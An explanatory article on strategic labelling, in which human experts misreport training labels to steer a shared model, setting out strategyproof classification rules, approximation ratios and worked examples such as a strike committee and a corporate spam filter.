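# Strategic labelling: why experts with conflicting views may misreport training labels

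## How several people's labels become one model, and what counts as misreporting

Strategic labelling means giving a training example a label one does not believe, in order to change what a machine-learning model learns from it. It arises in supervised learning, where people supply examples (the training data) with answers attached (the labels), and a program works out a general rule from them. Organisations that build search engines, spam filters and chatbots often pool labels from many people to train a single model that serves everyone. A labeller may care how that model behaves. If the other people's labels seem likely to make it behave in ways the labeller thinks are wrong, the labeller has a reason to choose labels for their effect on the model.

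Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical example about people whom search companies hire to score how well web pages answer a query. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines put the car manufacturer's website on top. An animal lover who knows this may give that site a much lower score than it deserves, hoping to move pages about the cat up the ranking. A car enthusiast may respond by scoring car pages too high. Like every case that matters here, the example has an ambiguous input, people with different interests, and one ranking for all of them.

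### From labels to a classifier

The simplest models sort inputs into two groups. In a website's filter for abusive comments, for example, an input is a comment and a label is "hide" or "show". A classifier is a function that assigns one of these two labels to every possible comment. The learning rule is the procedure that turns the reported labels into a classifier.

The designer of a learning rule normally fixes in advance a set of allowed classifiers, called a "concept class". Without such a limit, a program could memorise the training comments and have no basis for classifying new ones. Suppose this website's filter can only count swear words and hide every comment whose count reaches some threshold. Three labellers, Ana, Ben and Carla, look at the same five comments. The table gives their true labels, meaning the labels they sincerely think the comments should get.

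| Swear words in the comment | Ana | Ben | Carla | Filter that hides at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | show | show | hide | show |
| 2 | hide | show | hide | show |
| 3 | hide | show | hide | show |
| 4 (quotes a song lyric) | show | show | show | show |
| 5 | hide | hide | hide | hide |
| Labels the filter contradicts | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 15 in total |

Ana and Carla both want to hide the comments with two and three swear words but leave the song lyric, which has four, visible. No threshold on the number of swear words can do that. The natural response is to pick the allowed classifier that makes the fewest errors on the reported labels. This best-fit rule is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If all three people report their true labels, the rule sets the threshold at five, which gives 5 errors on the 15 labels. The next best threshold is two, which gives 6.

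Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, put these quantities into symbols. Let there be *k* inputs, let *Y*ᵢ(*x*) be labeller *i*'s true label for input *x*, and let *c* be a classifier. The labeller's error is the share of inputs on which the classifier contradicts that labeller's true labels:

*R*ᵢ(*c*) = (number of inputs *x* with *c*(*x*) ≠ *Y*ᵢ(*x*)) / *k*

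Total error is the weighted average over all *n* labellers, with weights that add up to one:

*R*(*c*) = *w*₁*R*₁(*c*) + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ(*c*)

With the threshold at five, Ana's error is 40%, Ben's is 0% and Carla's is 60%, so with equal weights the total error is 33%. The weights express how much the decision maker values each person's view. If the website gave Ben half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the same filter would have a total error of 25%.

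The example also assumes shared inputs, meaning that all labellers care about the same inputs and differ only on the labels. It considers only five comments, although the filter is meant for the thousands still to come. Meir and colleagues study both the problem of fitting a fixed set of inputs and that of doing well on future ones. They show that, under the standard assumptions of learning theory, the second problem reduces to the first.

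### A model without a correct answer

Total error measures only disagreement with the labellers. Meir and colleagues state that their model contains no "ground truth" and that the aim is to classify in the way that will satisfy the labellers most. Ana and Ben want different things from the filter, and nobody in the example is wrong about the comment with two swear words.

This suits some labelling tasks better than others. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a scale from observable to subjective. Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document has one right answer, and a labeller who gives another number has made a mistake. Deciding whether a passage is sexist or political requires people to draw on their own background and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect answers to vary, with no single true label. Image labelling lies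 in between, since guidelines can settle most pictures but some stay ambiguous. For tasks near the observable end, a low total error is weaker evidence that a classifier is good, because labellers can make the same mistake.

### Four explanations for one odd label

Suppose Ana's reported label for the song lyric is "hide". The website's staff see only that label, which could have arisen in at least four ways.

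Ana may really think that four swear words are abusive even in a quotation, in which case "hide" is her true label and she disagrees with the other two. Such honest disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets for training chatbots, in which several people compare two answers to the same prompt. The annotators disagreed on which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these cases, matters of taste or interpretation, such as an answer's length or an unclear prompt, played a part in more than three quarters. The case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that some annotators were persistently stricter than others, a pattern that random slips would not produce.

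She may have made a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates legitimate variation between people from annotation errors, which come from sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or trouble with the interface. Better training and clearer guidelines can remove many of these errors, but no guideline will make Ana and Ben want the same filter.

She may have wanted to finish early. A labeller who is paid by the comment can mark everything with a swear word as "hide" without reading any further. She does this deliberately, but to save time, and need not care what the filter does afterwards. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about a current form of this, in which online workers use language models to write their answers. Of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers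 from such workers, 44 had noticed it, and 28 of those 44 mentioned suspiciously fast completion as a sign. The survey covered free text, so it doesn't show how often this happens with labels, and Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that some use went undetected.

Or Ana read the comment carefully, thinks the website should show it, and reported "hide" to influence the filter. Only this is misreporting in the sense used from here on, which requires that the reported label differs from the labeller's own true label and that the labeller chose it to influence the result. A sincere labeller with an unusual view does not misreport, and neither does a careless one.

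Ana gains from her false label. With it in the data, a threshold of five contradicts 6 of the 15 reported labels and a threshold of two contradicts only 5, so the best-fit rule now sets the threshold at two. The new filter hides the comments with two and three swear words, as she wanted. It also hides the song lyric, which she did not want, but her error, measured against her true labels, still drops from 40% to 20%. Ben's error rises from zero to 60%, and the total number of errors against everyone's true labels rises from 5 to 6.

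Ana succeeds because she is pivotal, meaning that her report changes the result. If Carla had shared Ben's views, the same lie would not have moved the threshold. Ana therefore needs some idea of what the others will report and how the filter works before she can be confident that lying will help her. This limits how often people can manipulate a model successfully, though perhaps it has less effect on how often they try. Meir and colleagues point out that people who do not fully understand a learning algorithm may still try to bias it, and that their false labels contaminate the data even when their strategy is poor.

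It is hard to tell the four apart after the fact. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the prompts and the answers. This can show that annotators disagreed over length, but not whether someone who rated the long answer as far worse really thought so. Their figures are good evidence that disagreement is not mostly error, but they do not measure misreporting. The usual quality checks are not much help either. Asking the same question twice will expose a labeller who clicks at random, but Ana would give the same false answer both times. Explaining more clearly how the filter works might only help her misreport more effectively.

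The same motive applies to the systems that companies train today. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider labellers who compare a chatbot's answers and misstate their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) use the term "strategic noise" for errors that people introduce for their own benefit, and place it between random error and sabotage. Ana wants the filter to work well by her own standards, not to wreck it, so she would have no reason to lie if a designer made honesty serve her at least as well.

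### Rules that give no reason to lie

A learning rule is strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write *M* for the rule and *M*(*r*, others) for the classifier it produces when labeller *i* reports the labels *r*. The condition is

*R*ᵢ(*M*(*Y*ᵢ, others)) ≤ *R*ᵢ(*M*(*r*, others))

for every labeller *i*, every set of true labels *Y*ᵢ, every alternative report *r* and every combination of reports from the others. Error on both sides counts against the labeller's true labels, since those are what the labeller cares about. If the rule involves a lottery, the expected error takes the place of the error. One exception is enough to break the condition, so Ana's lie already proves that the best-fit rule is not strategyproof for this filter.

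The definition is demanding so that a labeller facing a strategyproof rule can report honestly without predicting what anyone else will do. The designer can then treat the reports as true labels and concentrate on reducing error, at least if the labellers understand that lying gains them nothing. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that this requires no payments and no checking of labels. Payments can also make honesty worthwhile, but Meir and colleagues set them aside because legal or ethical objections often rule them out.

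Strategyproofness alone is nevertheless easy to achieve. The website could use a filter that shows every comment, whatever the labellers report. This rule is strategyproof because no false report can change the result, but it is useless because it ignores the labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla all wanted every comment hidden, the filter would contradict all 15 of their labels, while an allowed classifier (a threshold of one) would contradict none.

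A designer therefore needs a second measure, of how much accuracy a rule gives up. The approximation ratio states how many times more errors, at worst, a rule makes than the best allowed classifier, counted against true labels. A rule has a ratio of α if

*R*(*M*(true labels)) ≤ α × (lowest total error of any allowed classifier)

holds for every possible set of true labels. The best-fit rule has a ratio of 1 when people are honest, by construction. The filter that ignores everyone has no finite ratio at all, because in the case where all three want everything hidden the lowest possible error is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero.

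A middle option is to appoint one labeller as dictator and fit the filter to that person's labels alone. This is also strategyproof, because the dictator gets the best allowed classifier by labelling honestly and nobody else's labels affect the result. But if there are ten equally weighted labellers, and the dictator wants every comment shown while the other nine want every comment hidden, this rule makes nine times as many errors as necessary.

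Huang and colleagues describe the approximation ratio as measuring the "price of strategyproofness". The ratio covers only the worst case, so a rule with a ratio of 3 may still come close to the best classifier on most real data, and the ratio does not show how often bad cases occur. Researchers can use it to compare rules without assuming anything about what the labellers think, and much of the research on strategic labelling consists of finding the lowest ratio that a strategyproof rule can reach in a given setting.

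### Where the subject came from

The first work dealt with numbers rather than two-way labels. In *Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression*, Perote Peña and Perote Peña (2003) proposed a family of methods for fitting a straight line to points supplied by different people, which they believed to be immune to manipulation. Chen and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof and restored the result for a narrower family. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia brought the question into machine learning, where a model must also do well on inputs that nobody has labelled. By their own account, they were the first to study incentives in a general machine-learning framework. Two-way labels followed in 2008, when Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein analysed the smallest nontrivial case in *Strategyproof classification under constant hypotheses*. In that case, the only allowed classifiers are one that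 answers yes to every input and one that answers no to every input. The same three researchers went beyond this pair of classifiers in *Strategyproof Classification with Shared Inputs* by assuming shared inputs.

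## A strike committee: one yes-or-no decision from many labels

Committees often have to choose between "yes to everything" and "no to everything". Meir and colleagues give the example of a committee that represents teaching assistants at the Hebrew University and has to decide about an ongoing strike. Each member represents one department and reports how many of its assistants support the strike and how many oppose it. The committee adds up the numbers and follows the larger total. In the economics department, 60% of the assistants oppose the strike. Their representative, who has studied game theory, sees that most of them would be better off if the report said that all of them oppose it.

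In labelling terms, each teaching assistant is an input, each department's representative is a labeller, and the true labels are the assistants' real opinions, "yes" or "no" to the strike. The two allowed classifiers are "strike", which assigns yes to everyone, and "no strike", which assigns no to everyone. A department's error is the share of its assistants who wanted the other decision, and its weight is its size. The representatives speak for different people, so they do not share inputs, but this makes no difference here because each classifier treats all inputs alike and only the number of yes and no labels matters.

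Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three departments of 50 assistants each. The table shows the reported supporters and opponents in three situations.

| Department | All honest | Only economics exaggerates | All exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 yes, 30 no | 0 yes, 50 no | 0 yes, 50 no |
| Biology | 30 yes, 20 no | 30 yes, 20 no | 50 yes, 0 no |
| Law | 30 yes, 20 no | 30 yes, 20 no | 50 yes, 0 no |
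| Total | 80 yes, 70 no | 60 yes, 90 no | 100 yes, 50 no |
| Decision | strike | no strike | strike |

If everyone is honest, the strike goes ahead and 60% of the economists get a decision they did not want. If only the economists' representative exaggerates, the committee calls the strike off, and that share falls to 40%. Across all three departments, however, the number of assistants who get a decision they did not want rises from 70 to 80.

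### The smallest example

Meir and colleagues show the same effect with only five inputs. Labeller 1 has three of them, with true labels yes, yes and no. Labeller 2 has the other two, both with a true label of no. If both labellers are honest, there are two yes labels and three no labels, so the best-fit rule returns "no to everything". This contradicts two of labeller 1's three true labels, an error of 2/3.

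Now labeller 1 reports their single no as a yes. The count becomes three to two in favour of yes, so the best-fit rule returns "yes to everything". Labeller 1's error drops to 1/3, because the classifier now contradicts their true labels only on the input they misreported. Labeller 2's error rises from zero to 100%, and total errors against the true labels rise from two to three.

A labeller with a single input cannot gain by lying. If their true label is yes and the result is no, the only possible lie is to report no, which adds to the side that is already winning. Labeller 1 could gain only because they had labels on both sides and could misreport the minority to help the majority. This is one reason to let people vote for themselves. According to Meir and colleagues, major decisions at the university usually do require all teaching assistants to gather and hold a standard vote, though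 a much smaller group makes most other decisions. Having a single input prevents useful lies only when labels are yes-or-no, since someone who reports a single number can pull an average their way by overstating it.

With several inputs, the economics representative can find the best lie without guessing what the others will report, unlike Ana with the comment filter. The decision depends only on the totals, so changing a yes to a no can never make a strike more likely. Announcing unanimous opposition is therefore at least as good for the department's majority as any other report, whatever the other representatives do.

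American states face the same incentive in presidential elections. All but two give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so a 60–40 split among voters enters the national count as 100–0. The allocation rule is public law, so nobody is lying, but the effect on the total is the same. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, prove that if every group has less than half the total weight, winner-take-all is the best choice for each group's members regardless of what the other groups choose. In 2004, Colorado voters rejected a proposal to divide the state's electoral votes in proportion to the popular vote, with only 34.1% in favor. Calculations that Kikuchi and Koriyama cite suggest that the change would have made Colorado's citizens worse off.

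### Projected majority

If every labeller wants to exaggerate, the designer can build the exaggeration into the rule. The projected majority rule of Meir and colleagues has three steps:

1. Count the yes and no labels that each labeller reports.
2. Replace all of a labeller's labels with whichever label is in the majority, and treat an exact tie as yes.
3. Add up the replaced labels of all labellers and return the classifier with the larger total, with a tie again going to yes.

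In the five-input example, step 2 turns labeller 1's labels into three yeses and leaves labeller 2's two noes unchanged. The rule returns "yes to everything", which labeller 1 could previously get only by lying.

The rule works for any pair of classifiers, because only the inputs they disagree on affect the choice. Suppose the website in the earlier example allowed only two filters, one hiding comments with at least two swear words and the other hiding comments with at least five. The filters disagree about the comments with two, three and four swear words. Ana and Carla each want to hide two of these three comments, while Ben wants to show all of them. Projected majority counts six labels for hiding and three for showing, so it picks the stricter filter. This is again the result Ana got with her false label.

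To see that the rule is strategyproof, suppose that it returns no. A labeller with mostly no labels already has the preferred result. A labeller with mostly yes labels would like to change it, but the rule already counts all of that person's inputs as yes, so a false report cannot add to the yes count. Several such labellers cannot add to it together either. They would need someone with mostly no labels to report yes, and that person would be worse off if the result changed. The same reasoning applies, with the labels exchanged, when the rule returns yes.

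The argument about coalitions has a small gap. A labeller with exactly as many yes as no labels loses nothing by switching sides, and could do so as a favour to a colleague. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) proves protection against coalitions for a rule that includes this one as a special case, but only when every labeller has an odd number of inputs, which rules out such ties. Protection against a single liar doesn't require this condition.

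The limit on errors follows from counting. Let *m* be the total number of inputs, of which *P* have a true label of yes and *N* have a true label of no. Suppose the rule returns yes. It then makes *N* errors, whereas it would have made *P* errors by returning no.

- Labellers who lean towards yes must have at least half of all inputs, or *m*/2, because otherwise the rule would have returned no.
- At least half of these labellers' true labels are yes, so *P* is at least *m*/4.
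- *N* is therefore at most 3*m*/4, which is at most 3*P*.

The rule thus makes at most three times as many errors as the better classifier, and the same holds if it returns no. The second step also implies that projected majority can return a decision only if at least a quarter of the true labels support it, so it always follows a majority of more than 75%. This guarantee is probably more informative for a strike vote than the ratio. Meir and colleagues say that a ratio of 2 or 3 is not very useful once the lowest possible error exceeds 5–10%, and in a close vote the lowest possible error is nearly 50%. But the wrong decision in a close vote disappoints only a few more people than the right one.

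### Why no fixed rule does better

Under projected majority, a department split 26 to 24 counts as much as a unanimous one of the same size. Meir and colleagues prove that even a rule that uses the exact numbers cannot guarantee a ratio below 3 if it is deterministic, meaning it involves no lottery, and gives labellers no reason to lie. Their proof compares three sets of true labels for two labellers, who have five inputs each in the version below.

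| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 5 yes, 0 no | 5 yes, 0 no | 3 yes, 2 no |
| Labeller 2 | 2 yes, 3 no | 0 yes, 5 no | 0 yes, 5 no |
| Errors if the rule returns yes | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Errors if the rule returns no | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Cases A and B differ only in labeller 2's labels, and labeller 2 prefers no in both. If a rule returned yes in one case and no in the other, labeller 2 could turn the yes into a no by falsely reporting the labels from the other case. A strategyproof rule must therefore return the same answer in A and B. Labeller 1 prefers yes in both B and C, so by the same argument the rule must return the same answer in those two cases.

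The rule therefore gives the same answer in all three cases. It makes seven errors in case C if that answer is yes, or seven in case A if it is no. The minimum in each of those cases is three, so the ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33. With 2*t* + 1 inputs per labeller, split *t* + 1 to *t* where the table has three to two, the ratio is (3*t* + 1)/(*t* + 1). The ratio rises with the number of inputs, from 7/3 at *t* = 2 to about 2.9 at *t* = 20, and approaches 3 as *t* grows.

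The proof makes no assumption about how a rule works, so more elaborate processing of the labels cannot help. If someone wants a yes, their honest "3 yes, 2 no" has to produce the same result as "5 yes, 0 no", because any rule that treated the two differently would reward the exaggeration.

### A lottery with squared weights

A designer who accepts some randomness can reduce the ratio to 2, though not with the most obvious method, a random dictator. This method picks one labeller at random, with probability proportional to their number of inputs, and returns the classifier that labeller prefers. It is strategyproof, but in the worst case it is hardly better than projected majority. For example, suppose ten labellers have 101 inputs each. Nine have only no labels, and the tenth has 51 yes labels and 50 no labels. Returning no makes 51 errors, and returning yes makes 959. The random dictator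 returns yes with probability 1/10, so its expected number of errors is about 142, or 2.8 times the minimum.

Meir and colleagues solve this with a lottery that starts with steps 1 and 2 of projected majority, then returns yes or no with probabilities proportional to the squares of the two totals. In the example the totals are 101 and 909, a ratio of 1 to 9, so the ratio of their squares is 1 to 81. The probability of a yes falls from 1/10 to 1/82, and the expected number of errors falls to about 62, or 1.2 times the minimum. Like projected majority, the lottery is strategyproof because a false report can only make the labeller's preferred result less likely.

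A short calculation shows that the ratio never exceeds 2. Let *r* be the error of the better classifier. The two classifiers contradict each other on every input, so the error of the worse one is 1 − *r*. Let *w* be the share of inputs that belong to labellers who prefer the better classifier. The remaining labellers have a share of 1 − *w*, and at least half of their true labels go against the better classifier, so *r* is at least (1 − *w*)/2. Rearranging gives

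1 − *r* ≤ *r* × (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*)

The expected error of the lottery is

[*w*² × *r* + (1 − *w*)² × (1 − *r*)] / [*w*² + (1 − *w*)²]

Substituting the first line into the second shows that the numerator is at most *r* × [*w*² + (1 − *w*)(1 + *w*)], which equals *r*. The denominator is smallest at *w* = ½, where it also equals ½. The expected error is therefore at most 2*r*.

No strategyproof lottery can guarantee less. Any such lottery must return yes with the same probability in cases A, B and C, since otherwise one of the labellers could lie to make their preferred answer more likely. If this probability is at least one half, the expected number of errors in case C is at least five, while the minimum possible is three. If it is below one half, the same holds for case A. The ratio of expected errors to the minimum is therefore at least 5/3 in one of these cases, and this bound approaches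 2 as the number of inputs per labeller grows.

The improvement holds only on average over many draws. In the example with ten labellers, projected majority would always return no, while the lottery has a small chance of returning a yes that almost nobody wants. A company that trains many models might accept that risk more readily than a committee deciding on one strike.

The results also extend to decisions based on samples, such as when each representative has asked only some of the department's assistants. Strictly speaking, no rule is strategyproof in this case. A representative whose department mostly opposes the strike, but who asked mostly supporters, has a reason to misreport the answers. Meir and colleagues show that this adds little error if the samples are large and people are honest whenever they cannot gain by lying. A large sample will almost always show a clear majority correctly,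 and a labeller whose inputs divide almost equally adds little to the total error by lying. The squared-weight lottery then has an expected error of at most twice the minimum plus a small margin. Their formula for a sufficient sample is very cautious, and requires about 35,000 labels from each of ten labellers for a margin of ten percentage points.

### If everyone exaggerates

The last column of the strike table shows what happens under the ordinary best-fit rule when all three representatives claim unanimity. The economists' exaggeration no longer changes the decision, because the biology and law representatives exaggerate too. The reported totals are 100 to 50, the same totals that projected majority would compute from honest reports in step 2. Whenever every labeller exaggerates to unanimity, the best-fit rule and projected majority return the same classifier, except perhaps in an exact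 tie. Universal lying therefore causes no more errors than the truthful rule, and the limit of three times the minimum errors applies to both.

The limit holds even if only some labellers exaggerate, or if they exaggerate by different amounts. If the best-fit rule returns yes, then at least half of the reported labels are yes. Labellers who lean towards yes have at least half as many true yes labels as they report, and those who lean towards no never report more yes labels than they have. So at least a quarter of all true labels are yes, as in the proof for projected majority. Meir and colleagues remark informally that rules that aren't strategyproof can achieve similar ratios if people lie only when it benefits them.

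This weakens the case for projected majority, but it still has some advantages. Under the best-fit rule, an honest representative loses influence to one who exaggerates, as biology and law do when only economics lies. The committee also ends up with worthless figures about what the assistants think, which matters if it wants to use those figures for anything else. But when everyone is honest, the best-fit rule always finds the minimum, which projected majority sometimes misses. A designer who expects most labellers to be honest anyway may therefore do better with the best-fit rule, though these proofs can't establish whether that expectation is right.

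Universal exaggeration also harms the people who practise it. The second half of Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem is that when every group uses winner-take-all, some other arrangement would make every group better off on average. They illustrate this with an imaginary union of Florida and New York, with 29 votes each, and Wyoming, with 3. They assume that every margin of victory within a state is equally likely and that the states vote independently. Under winner-take-all, any two states outvote the third, so a voter in any of the three is on the winning side 62.5% of the time. That figure would rise to about 63.5% in all three states if the decision depended on the sum of their percentage margins, weighted equally, because a state with a narrow margin would then give way to one with a wide margin.

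Simply dividing each state's votes in proportion would not have this effect. It would raise the figure to about 66.6% for Florida and New York but lower it to 51.7% for Wyoming. Any arrangement that accounts for margins gives each state a reason to return to winner-take-all, so the states would need a binding agreement to keep it. Projected majority does not solve this problem, since it produces the same decisions as universal exaggeration.

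### Adding outside advice

A designer may have information besides the reports. The strike committee, for example, might have seen an independent opinion poll. Balkanski and Zhu study how much a strategyproof rule can be improved by such advice when the advice may be wrong. In their model, the advice is a single suggestion, "yes" or "no", about which classifier has the lower total error.

Their deterministic rule is projected majority with one addition. After step 2, it adds *m* × (2 − γ)/(2 + γ) extra labels on the side that the advice supports, where γ is a parameter greater than 0 and at most 2. A smaller γ means more trust in the advice. The rule remains strategyproof because no labeller's report affects the extra labels. It makes at most 1 + γ times the minimum errors if the advice is right, and at most 1 + 4/γ times the minimum if the advice is wrong.

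With γ = 1 and the 150 teaching assistants, the rule adds 50 labels, as if another department of the same size unanimously agreed with the poll. Suppose the poll correctly suggests "no strike" but the rule returns "strike". To reach half of the 200 labels, the departments in favour must have at least 100 assistants, of whom at least 50 really support the strike. At most 100 people then oppose it, so the ratio is at most 2. If the poll wrongly suggests "strike", the departments in favour need only 50 assistants to reach the same total. As few as 25 people may then support the strike while 125 oppose it, which gives a ratio of 5.

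Balkanski and Zhu also add advice to the squared-weight lottery. They divide the advised side's total by γ, which is at most 1, before squaring it. The two limits are then 1 + γ and 1 + 1/γ.

| γ | Fixed rule, advice right | Fixed rule, advice wrong | Lottery, advice right | Lottery, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 17 | 1.25 | 5 |

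At γ = 2 the fixed rule ignores the advice, and at γ = 1 so does the lottery. Below those values, trusting the advice is much riskier with the fixed rule. To bring the ratio down to 1.5 when the poll is right, the committee has to accept a ratio of up to 9 with the fixed rule when the poll is wrong, compared with 3 with the lottery. The advice must also come from someone with no stake in the strike, since anyone who could influence the poll would have a new way to manipulate the decision.

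These gains depend on having only two classifiers. Balkanski and Zhu prove that with three or more, in some cases a deterministic strategyproof rule cannot benefit much from correct advice unless it places no limit on the errors that wrong advice can cause.

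## Managers training a spam filter: labels tied together by the classifier

Most learning rules choose from far more than two classifiers. Meir and colleagues give the example of a large organisation that wants to reduce congestion in its internal email. Its managers review the last 1,000 messages on the "all employees" mailing list and label each as work-related or spam, and a program learns a spam filter from these labels. The managers will probably agree about an advertisement for Viagra or a Christmas bonus announcement, but they may well disagree about a message saying Joe from Sales has gone to lunch.

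The manager of research and development (R&D) considers about 90% of the messages from Sales unimportant and might label all of them as spam. The Sales manager suspects that colleagues think this way and might label every Sales message as work-related, including those the Sales manager considers spam. Each expects the other managers' labels to bias the filter in the wrong direction and exaggerates to compensate.

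All the managers receive this mailing list and label the same messages, so the example satisfies the assumption of shared inputs. The strike committee example did not need this assumption, but with a larger set of classifiers, the assumption strongly affects how much accuracy a strategyproof rule has to lose.

### Three messages from Sales

Suppose three of the messages come from Sales. The Sales and HR managers think two of them are work-related (+) and one is spam (−), while the R&D manager thinks all three are spam.

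| Message | Sales | HR | R&D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New price list | + | + | − | + |
| Customer visit | + | + | − | + |
| Joe's lunch break | − | − | − | − |

If the filter can treat each message separately, the organisation can follow the majority on each one. The filter then passes the price list and the customer visit and blocks the lunch break. This contradicts two labels, both from R&D, which is the fewest possible. No manager can gain by lying. Each manager has one vote on each message, so a false label can only help the other side on that message, as with a teaching assistant who votes in person, and it has no effect on the other two. The best-fit rule is therefore strategyproof when the filter can assign any combination of labels.

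Now suppose the filter recognises only the sender, so it has to pass or block all three messages. There are five spam labels and four work-related ones, so the best-fit rule blocks everything from Sales. The Sales manager can reverse this by labelling the lunch-break message as work-related, which makes the count five to four in favour of passing. The filter then contradicts one of the Sales manager's true labels instead of two, but total errors against everyone's true labels rise from four to five.

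The managers hold the same opinions in both cases, and only the filter is different. Sales now has a reason to lie about the lunch break because that label also affects how the filter classifies the price list. The incentive to lie therefore requires both a disagreement and a link between inputs.

The false label is also on the only message that all three managers agree about. Sales already labels the two disputed messages "work-related", so it has no stronger label to give them. Someone who wants the filter to pass more messages can only mislabel messages they consider spam, which their colleagues may well consider spam too. For the comment filter, Ana likewise mislabelled a song lyric that all three labellers wanted to stay visible. An R&D manager who marks everything from Sales as spam misreports only the roughly 10% that R&D finds useful, which Sales presumably finds useful too.

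An organisation could therefore miss manipulation if it looked only in the areas where its managers are known to disagree. One manager labelling a message differently when all the others agree is probably a better warning sign, though an honest mistake would look the same.

### Why filters link messages

A real filter can't rely on a separate vote for each message, because it must also classify messages that nobody has labelled. Meir, Almagor and colleagues (2011), in *Tight Bounds for Strategyproof Classification*, note that this requires restricting the set of classifiers. For example, a filter can use the labels on the price list to classify next month's only if it treats the two alike.

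Practical constraints can have the same effect even when there is nothing to predict. Meir and colleagues mention apartment buildings with central heating, where tenants want the heating on at different hours but the system should run for at least three hours at a time to be efficient. If the choice is between one three-hour block and no heating, a tenant who wants heat for only two of those hours is in the same position as Sales, and may claim to want it for all three.

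### Voting on one issue at a time

Economists had studied the same problem in elections. *Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) considers voters who choose a subset from a list of objects, where any subset can win, as when a club can admit as many new members as it likes. It assumes that a voter who likes an object wants it included whatever else the group chooses. The rules that nobody can manipulate are then exactly those that decide each object separately and in which extra support never hurts an object. A majority vote on each message is one such rule. Another would let a price list through if a single manager wanted it, but a message about lunch breaks only if every manager did.

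*Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) examines votes in which some combinations of candidates cannot be chosen. In one example, three voters can choose candidate *x*, candidate *y* or nobody, and a candidate needs all three votes. Two voters support *y*. The third prefers *x*, but would rather have *y* than nobody. If the third voter honestly votes for *x*, nobody is chosen, so this voter does better by voting for *y*. If the group could choose both candidates, the third voter could honestly support both.

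Their general result depends on how far a decision splits into independent parts. Suppose the organisation's filter has a switch for each sender, which passes or blocks all of that sender's messages. The decision about Sales is then independent of the decision about HR, and each has only two outcomes. Many strategyproof rules exist for such decisions, including a majority vote in which each manager supports the setting they prefer. But suppose the switch for Sales has a third setting, which passes only messages with attachments. Barberà and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule must then let one manager dictate the setting for Sales, though another manager may dictate the setting for HR.

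This is closely related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It states that if at least three candidates can win and voters may rank the candidates in any order, every deterministic voting rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. Barberà and colleagues derive the theorem from their own result by treating each candidate as an object and allowing only subsets that contain exactly one object. The decision then has no independent parts and at least three outcomes, so any rule that can't be manipulated must be a dictatorship.

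For a spam filter, the theorem's candidates are the allowed classifiers, and each labeller ranks them by how many of the labeller's own labels each classifier contradicts. With two classifiers, the theorem allows rules such as projected majority. With three or more, it can rule out every rule except dictatorship, provided that the managers' labels can produce enough different rankings. This condition fails for a filter that classifies three messages separately. There are eight possible classifiers, but a manager who most wants to pass all three messages must rank "block all three" last. Since many rankings are impossible, the theorem does not apply, and majority voting on each message remains strategyproof.

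Logic can also link judgments. For example, three judges may have to decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable only if both are true. One judge accepts both claims, a second accepts only that the contract existed, and a third accepts only that the defendant broke it. If the court takes a majority vote on each claim and derives the verdict from the results, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. The second judge can prevent this by falsely denying that the contract existed. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves an impossibility theorem for logically connected claims that is similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

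Part of the difficulty comes from combining opinions under a restriction, even if everyone is honest. Maniquet and Mongin (2015) consider a group that sorts objects into three or more categories and may not leave any category empty. They require a rule to respect unanimous opinions and to classify each object using only the opinions about that object. Only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions.

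### Choosing a dictator

If the organisation wants a deterministic strategyproof rule that works for any set of allowed filters, it can do little better than letting one labeller, a "dictator", choose the filter. The obvious choice of dictator is the labeller with the largest weight. According to Meir and colleagues, with *n* labellers this rule makes at most 2*n* − 1 times the minimum number of errors, and it reaches that ratio in the worst case. For ten managers, the ratio is 19.

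They also prove that for some sets of classifiers, the ratio of every deterministic strategyproof rule grows in proportion to *n*, even if all labellers have equal weight. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, along with an elaborate construction to show that labels can produce the rankings the theorem requires. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a similar limit for chatbots trained on human preferences.

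Even the simple random dictator lottery, which was of little use to the strike committee, does much better here. It remains strategyproof because no label affects anyone's chance of winning the draw. In the example with three messages from Sales, each manager is equally likely to win. If Sales or HR wins, the filter passes everything and makes five errors. If R&D wins, it blocks everything and makes four. The expected number of errors is (5 + 5 + 4)/3, or about 4.67, compared with a minimum of 4.

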